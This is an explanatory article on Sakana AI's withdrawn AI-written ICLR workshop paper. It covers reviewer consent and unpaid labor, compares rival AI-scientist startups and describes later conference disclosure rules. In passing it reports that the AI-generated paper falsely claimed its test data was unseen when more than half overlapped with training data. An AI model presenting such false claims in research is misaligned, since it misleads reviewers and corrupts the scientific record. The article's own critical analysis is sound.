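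### The reasons for withdrawal

Sakana AI wrote in its March 2025 announcement that AI researchers and other scientists still had to decide whether they wanted AI-generated manuscripts in the same venues as human-written ones. TechCrunch reported on March 12 that the company also cited transparency and respect for ICLR's conventions. In the technical report a month later, Yamada and colleagues wrote that they wanted to avoid setting a premature precedent for putting purely AI-generated research into "the official scientific record". They wrote in *Nature* that the scientific community first needed clear standards for "disclosure and evaluation".

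The first explanation leaves open whether journals and conferences should publish such papers at all. The *Nature* article seems to assume they will once there are rules.

The withdrawal kept the paper out of the workshop's proceedings, but Sakana posted all three papers on GitHub, and the team reprinted them in the technical report and the supplement to the *Nature* article. Reprinting the paper in the supplement is largely consistent with withdrawing it from the workshop. The supplement labels it as an example of what the system can do and includes the team's criticisms, and the article's human authors take responsibility for it. In the proceedings, it would have counted as a contribution to knowledge about neural networks.

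Still, Sakana lost little by withdrawing the paper. The company kept the review scores and the publicity, and gave up only a place in the proceedings and a final decision from the organizers.

### The safeguards

In the United States and Canada, universities have committees that must approve research on human participants, often called institutional review boards (IRBs). The participants in this study were the peer reviewers, and the University of British Columbia's behavioral research ethics board approved it under protocol number H24-02652. Yamada and colleagues list two team members at the same university as responsible for the application, with Cong Lu leading the approval process and Jeff Clune overseeing it. Researchers normally apply to their own university's board. Several of the article's authors work for Sakana or advise it as consultants. Clune receives no pay from the company,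 and the university reviewed these arrangements under its conflict of interest policies.

The organizers had also given permission, and reviewers could opt out. The team published reviews of the successful paper only with the reviewers' consent.

Keeping the papers off OpenReview was an unusual privilege by the standards of ICLR's main conference. Under its current author guidelines, the conference keeps a paper public and names its authors even if they withdraw it after the submission deadline. The ICLR 2027 program chairs argue that anyone who asks others to review a paper should be willing to be publicly associated with it, whatever the outcome. Sakana largely met that standard voluntarily by publishing the two unsuccessful papers and their low scores under its own name.

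In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues write that all AI-generated papers should be clearly labeled "in any public arena" and that they always label theirs. But the papers had no label during the review, because a label would have ended the blind test. The team favors transparency but leaves open whether reviewers should first judge work on its merits, so that prejudice against AI does not affect their scores.

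That prejudice is a real risk, but a paper's origin is also useful information. A reviewer who knew that a language model had written both the code and its description might have asked to compare them. In this case, the comparison would have exposed the paper's worst faults.

In its announcement, Sakana AI said it did not want the technology to develop to the point where "its sole purpose is to pass peer review", which would undermine the meaning of review. The technical report also warns that unscrupulous scientists might use AI to pad their CVs. These warnings are in tension with an experiment that measured success by passing peer review, and for which the researchers had written a prompt about what this workshop wanted. The team also released the system's code in April 2025, and one workshop's consent could not cover the reviewers who would later receive papers that other people made with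 that code.

### The dispute over reviewers' labor

Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers. On March 19, 2025, TechCrunch quoted Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who objected that developers of AI scientists were using peer review to evaluate their systems when nobody had consented to provide this free labor. Alexander Doria, a co-founder of the AI startup Pleias, argued that companies should pay researchers for such evaluations.

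Much of this anger was directed at Intology and Autoscience, two other startups with AI-written papers at ICLR workshops. TechCrunch reported that Sakana had told ICLR's leaders in advance and that the other two companies had not, which an ICLR spokesperson confirmed. Ashwinee Panda, whose workshop had turned Sakana down, made the same distinction, objecting to companies that submitted AI-written papers without first contacting the organizers, who therefore had no chance to refuse. The workshop's refusal shows that Sakana's request was genuine and that organizers could reasonably disagree about whether the experiment was a good use of their reviewers' time.

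The burden on ICBINB's reviewers was small. Three papers with three reviewers each required nine reviews. At four hours per review, a generous estimate for a four-page paper, that makes 36 hours of work, shared among several people. If the team had submitted all 37 manuscripts it chose from, the workshop would have needed 111 reviews, almost as many as for the 40 papers by human authors. Choosing three beforehand made the result less informative about the system but saved the reviewers most of that work.

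Experiments on reviewers are not unusual either. For its 2025 main conference, ICLR ran an IRB-approved study in which an AI system commented on 18,946 randomly selected reviews. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and about 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. But ICLR was trying to improve its own reviewing and gave reviewers help with work they were already doing, whereas Sakana's experiment gave reviewers extra work and tested a company's system.

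The organizers explicitly agreed to the experiment, but the reviewers' consent was less clear. Reviewers took part unless they opted out, so anyone who overlooked the notice counted as willing. Those who read the notice learned that the workshop was running a small experiment, but not that Sakana had supplied the papers or might advertise the scores. Some reviewers who were happy to help the workshop might not have wanted to help a company.

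*Human participants in AI research* (2023), a guide to research ethics, warns that concealing the nature or goals of a study conflicts with respect for participants' autonomy. Where deception is justified, it recommends telling participants the truth as soon as data collection ends. Sakana had a good reason to conceal which papers were AI-written, since the experiment depended on it, but naming the company would not have revealed which ones they were. The team has not published when it told the reviewers the details, but the result was in the press by March 12, a week after the workshop's decisions were due.

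The other authors at the workshop had even less say. Sakana later used the 40 human-authored papers as a comparison group, advertising that its own paper had scored higher than 55% of them. These authors could not opt out, and the team does not mention asking them in any of its accounts. The harm was slight because the comparison did not name anyone.

Sakana AI used the result for publicity. Its March 2025 announcement ends with a link to its job openings, and the company showed the paper again a year later when it announced the *Nature* article. Sakana also gained scientific credit, and other researchers gained the papers, the scores and an unusually candid list of faults. An ethics board's approval does not settle whether that is a fair exchange for volunteers' time, because such a board mainly considers whether a study treats its participants acceptably. A study can pass that test even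 if the company behind it should have paid them.

### Zochi and Carl

Intology calls its system, Zochi, an "Artificial Scientist". After Zochi's workshop papers were accepted, the company said that AI should not be credited as an author, and that it was discussing with the organizers whether and how to present the results. By then, reviewers had already evaluated the papers. Sakana's approach was better because the workshop organizers could refuse before anyone read a paper.

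Autoscience's Carl had more human help with its writing than the citation and formatting edits mentioned earlier. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI compares its result with that of an unnamed group whose description fits Autoscience. That group's papers were in the Tiny Papers track, which is for very short papers and has lower requirements than most ICLR workshops. People wrote the related work section and polished the language. According to Sakana, the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track accepted them because it aims to be inclusive. Sakana was describing a competitor, though it pointed readers to reviews the other group had published.

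| | AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana) | Carl (Autoscience) | Zochi (Intology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company tell ICLR beforehand? | Yes | No | No |
| Human involvement in the papers | Chose the papers but did not edit them | Wrote the related work section; edited language, citations and formatting | Some human oversight |
| Result | Scores above a workshop's threshold, no final decision | Accepted by a track with a lower bar | Accepted by workshops, then by a main conference |
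| Claim | First wholly AI-written paper to pass peer review | First AI system to produce peer-reviewed research | First AI system to pass peer review independently at a top-ranked conference |

Each company was first by its own definition. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues claim to be first, but they also cite the announcement in whose title Autoscience claims that Carl was first. The two claims differ in the word "fully", since people edited Carl's papers.

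Later in 2025, Intology announced that ACL, a leading language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by Zochi into its main proceedings. The announcement, reproduced in *zochi publishes a paper* on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the ICLR workshops, which accept about 60–70% of submissions. The ACL result is a stronger test of a system's output than Sakana's because the bar was higher and the conference actually decided to accept the paper. It does not overturn Sakana's narrower claim, since Yamada and colleagues had already listed Zochi and Carl among systems that involve "varying degrees of human oversight".

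### What the rules say now

ICLR has since answered both questions that Sakana left open. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and made them responsible for everything it produced. The program chairs wrote that even when a model produces an entire piece of research, "we still require a human author for accountability". ICLR therefore allows papers written wholly by AI, as long as a person takes responsibility for them and says how they were made.

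If a language model produces a substantial falsehood in a paper, ICLR treats it as a violation of its code of ethics by the human authors and can reject the paper. The compositional regularization paper could have been rejected under this rule. The AI system wrote that the network had not seen the test expressions during training, but even by the team's own count, more than half of the test set overlapped with the training set.

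The rule also requires authors to state an AI's role in the text of the submission, so reviewers know before they score the paper. Anyone who wanted to repeat Sakana's blind test at the main conference would need an exemption. Workshops have more freedom, since ICLR only recommended that those held in 2026 follow the main conference's policy.

Enforcing the rules takes still more of people's time. In November 2025, ICLR said it would reject papers that made extensive use of language models without disclosing it. Because software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, the organizers would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. In its review of that year's conference, ICLR (2026) reported that at least three people had examined each paper with suspicious references. It rejected every paper in which they confirmed that a reference was invented.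 This check would not have caught the successful Sakana paper's mistake about who introduced the LSTM, because the paper cited a real textbook.

For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on the use of AI. Under its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose AI use for tasks including proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results. ICLR only recommends disclosing AI use for drafting parts of the paper. Sakana emphasized that its system had written every word of the paper, but ICLR's disclosure rules are stricter for research than for writing.

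The 2027 rules also address the reviewers' workload. No author may submit more than 20 papers, and the limit is one for authors who have never published at a major machine learning venue and have no co-author who has. To explain the limits, the ICLR program chairs wrote that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot check the main claims. Under these limits, the team behind AI Scientist-v2 could not have submitted all 37 of its manuscripts under one person's name. ICLR also requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. The published terms of Sakana's agreement with ICBINB include no reviewing requirement.

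Other venues have different policies. At NeurIPS 2026, the chairs of the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, took what they called a conservative approach. They saw little benefit to the field in excessive use of AI to write such papers. NeurIPS explained that, in the chairs' view, submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto reviewers. The chairs used detection software to check whether authors followed the policy.

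Agents4Science, a conference that Stanford University and the company Together AI first held in 2025, by contrast required AI authorship. Its reviewers included AI systems based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose authors submitted their own system's work there. A company can get feedback from AI reviewers without taking up volunteers' time, but it will not learn whether human experts would accept the paper.
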